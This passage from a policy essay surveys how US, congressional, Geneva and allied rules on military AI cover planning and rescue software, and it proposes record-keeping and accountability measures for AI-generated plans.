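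Her office published its findings on 14 October. It surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for tactical decisions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts in the division that helps teach staff about the guidelines, but by February 2026 it had filled only three and was unlikely to fill the rest.

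### The revised targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine explains how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it or releasing the text, but Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future contrasts present practice, in which a human initiates each action, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

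Under human monitoring, an officer's silence would count as consent. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them, and it holds commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area. This is a useful starting point for planning software, because the weights in an objective function are numerical priorities.

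A Pentagon official, asked about the revision, said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current systems and the new chapter describes future ones. But the official did not define "critical". A decision to bomb a building must count, but it is much less clear whether the Pentagon would include choosing which three of 300 plans to show, or which road an ambulance should take.

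Joint targeting doctrine covers more of planning than Directive 3000.09 does, because targeting begins long before anyone launches a weapon. But it still concerns what to attack, and it is less binding than a directive because commanders may depart from doctrine in exceptional circumstances.

### Proposals in Congress

The most direct attempt to cover planning software is in the House draft of the annual defence bill. It would make the Pentagon establish or revise its policy on AI systems meant to support, recommend or "materially influence" operational decisions about using force. The draft specifically includes operational planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Software that drafts a battle plan would clearly qualify. Software that plans the river crossing might qualify if artillery covered the trucks, but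 software that routes an unarmed ambulance probably would not, because the decision doesn't involve using force.

A Senate committee approved different language on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes requirements for a way to intervene, a fallback to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are worth recording because a robot that takes a mined road without hitting a mine has the same fault as one that hits a mine.

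Most of the Senate language is about force. The committee took substantial portions of a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which defines the use of force as kinetic force "against a target". Under that definition, an army that sends a casualty down a dangerous road in an unarmed vehicle is not using force.

The committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to test systems against adaptive enemies. The published DASH-3 results did not show such tests. This testing would also need money, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

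None of this was law by mid-November. Democrats will take control of both chambers in the next Congress, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the defence bill's future uncertain.

### The Geneva mandate

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems.

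The mandate lets the experts recommend a binding protocol or something weaker, according to Anews. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations the month before.

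Supporters of a treaty argue that machines should not decide whom to kill and that nobody can properly answer for a weapon whose effects its users cannot predict. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A treaty would also be harder to discard than national policy. In the United States, one sentence in Trump's memorandum rescinded the previous president's memorandum.

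The United States and Russia have long resisted a binding treaty, arguing that existing law already governs every weapon. American officials have added that a ban would be premature and that autonomous functions could reduce civilian harm by making attacks more accurate. Sceptics also argue that inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, since the difference between a supervised weapon and an autonomous one may be a software setting. This is a serious objection to a ban that relies on inspections, but a weaker one to a rule that makes states test their weapons and keep records, because an investigator could examine the test results and records after an incident.

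Even a strong treaty might not cover planning software. The expert group's earlier drafts described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. If software recommends a strike and an officer orders it, the officer has intervened, so the definition does not cover software used this way, even if the officer approved the recommendation in eight seconds and saw no alternative.

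Negotiators could close part of that gap by requiring the officer to have enough time and information to make a real choice. But if they extended the treaty to every program that influences an attack, it would also have to cover supply schedules and maps. States that already oppose a narrow treaty would be even less likely to accept such a broad one.

### Instruments with a wider scope

The UN General Assembly began a separate discussion in December 2024 with a resolution on AI in the military domain. The resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of such systems and asked states for their views, specifically on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. A follow-up resolution in 2025 provided for informal talks in Geneva. Planning and rescue software clearly belong in this discussion, but the resolutions do not require states to keep records or test anything.

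REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, also covers more than weapons. The first took place in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", which calls for people to be able to understand, explain and trace what military AI produces. Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome. Neither the United States nor China was among them.

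A voluntary declaration that the United States launched in 2023 is more specific about documentation. Under it, states should make the methods, data sources and design of military AI transparent to their own defence personnel, who should be able to audit them. This would help the investigators of the lost vehicle, though not necessarily the soldier's family.

Allied standards differ in wording. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, contrasts the American phrase about human judgement with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "clear human responsibility". The British rules and the NATO principles apply to AI in defence generally, so they can cover unarmed robots. But under any of these standards, a commander still has to decide whether 30 seconds is enough time to approve an evacuation.

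The Red Cross has made the most practical recommendations on decision support. It says software should assist human judgement, not replace it, and users should have the training and time to check outputs against other information. It also points out that better information could let a force wait before attacking, so AI need not always speed up decisions. Most of this advice concerns the use of force. An army could apply the advice on checking outputs to evacuations unchanged, but the point about waiting fits them less well because delay can kill a casualty.

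The table below applies these texts to five kinds of system. Some entries depend on wording that Congress or the negotiators may still change.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva group's earlier drafts | House draft | UN resolutions and REAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that selects and attacks its own targets | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Separate software that ranks targets for an officer | Probably not | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
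| Software that drafts battle plans | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the plan involves force | Covered |
| Unarmed robot that chooses its own road | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not | Covered |
| Software that ranks casualties | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not | Covered |

The directive is the only binding rule in force, and it covers one of the five. The texts in the last column cover all five but are not binding on armies.

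### Making a delegated plan traceable

A plan is traceable if an investigator can find out afterwards how the software produced it and what each person contributed. Six measures would provide most of this information.

An armed force should name an officer responsible for the objective function. That officer would sign for the weights and limits, record the reasons for them and review them when the task changes. If somebody copied the loss limit for crewed ambulances into an uncrewed vehicle, a casualty's family would know who had to explain it. Recording this officer's name also makes it harder to blame only the officer who pressed the approval button.

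The software should log its inputs, settings and version. If a route planner follows a fixed procedure, investigators can use the log to rerun the calculation, then add the missing report of the anti-tank team and see whether the proposed road changes. In the invented case the road would change, which suggests that the fault lay in the data and the way the software handled old maps, not in the route calculation. If the planner chose roads at random to avoid being predictable, the log would also need to include the random number it used.

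Rerunning a language model is less reliable because the same request can produce a different plan, and the supplier may withdraw the version that produced the original. An army that uses one should save the full request and the plan, and arrange to keep access to that version.

A record of the options shown and rejected would show whether the officer ever saw the covered road. When software generates thousands of plans, it may be enough to store the ranking rule, the shortlist and a sample of the discarded plans. Investigators can recreate the rest if the software produces the same results each time.

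The time an officer spends reviewing a plan is easily measured but also easily misread. Eight seconds may be too short for an unfamiliar plan but reasonable for a routine one. If supervisors set a minimum of 30 seconds, busy officers may just wait before pressing the button. Review time is most useful alongside the officer's time limit and the number of other plans waiting, because those show what the commander demanded.

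Limits on use should be built into the software where possible. If a planner has been tested only with maps less than an hour old, the tester could approve it for those maps alone, and the software could refuse older ones or require a senior officer's permission. Refusing older maps outright might leave a casualty with no route, so a prominent warning and a named person to call may be safer.

Finally, a lost casualty, a lost vehicle or a serious near miss should trigger an inquiry. The investigators should come from outside the unit and be able to question the developer and the owner of the data. They also need authority to decide whether anyone neglected a duty. The Army's investigators in the Kuwait case did not have that authority.

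| Measure | What it would have done in the invented case | Nearest current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner of the objective function | Identified who weighed time against risk | None for the formula itself |
| Logged inputs and version | Shown that the map was 26 hours old | General principles; no specific duty for route planners |
| Options shown and rejected | Shown whether the officer saw the covered road | None |
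| Review time | Shown eight seconds, under a 30-second limit | None |
| Limits on use | Stopped or flagged the old map | Directive 3000.09, for weapons only |
| Incident inquiry | Found out why the drone crew's report missed the map | Ordinary military inquiries into deaths |

One binding American rule comes close to the second measure. Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon software teams have had to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If AI helped write the route planner, the army would need a record of which model was used, but the rule does not require a record of which map the finished planner used on the night the soldier died.

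Civilian law goes further in the European Union, where the AI Act classes software for emergency patient triage as high-risk and requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the requirement might not apply to a version of the same software that an army bought for its own medics.

### Cost, secrecy and speed

Record-keeping is likely to cost more in staff than in storage. If a brigade's software produces 200 plans a day and each record takes 50 megabytes, a year's records come to less than 4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. But somebody has to maintain the system, read samples and investigate failures, and the Pentagon has left most of its responsible-AI posts empty. A force with few staff could log every plan automatically and examine the logs only after an incident or in small random samples.

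Secrecy is a stronger objection to keeping a full log on the robot, because an enemy who captured it could get the threat map and the weights needed to predict its next route. Headquarters can keep the complete record while the vehicle stores only an encrypted summary of the decisions it makes after the radio link fails. That summary may be lost if the vehicle burns, so the vehicle should send short updates whenever the link returns.

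The army can keep records secret from the enemy and still share them with some outsiders. Cleared investigators and members of Congress can read a classified log, and the army can give a family the findings without the map. But officials can withhold what they know even when the records are good, as they did with the Minab report. A deadline that runs from the incident would be harder to evade than one that starts when the Pentagon declares its report complete.

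The objection about speed applies mainly to records that people have to write, since software can log a map and a timestamp without delaying anyone. If an officer had to spend 20 seconds filling in a form before the evacuation vehicle left, the casualty's chance of surviving on the direct road would fall by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly one extra death in every 430 such evacuations. The officer can avoid that delay by writing the reason after the vehicle has gone.

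In a memo of 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay when deciding on defences against drones. The memo also exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. To speed up decisions, it requires officials who reject a request to give a signed explanation, and every approval hurdle to have a responsible owner and a deadline. An army could use the same method for evacuations by requiring a name and a reason whenever someone refuses to send a robot.
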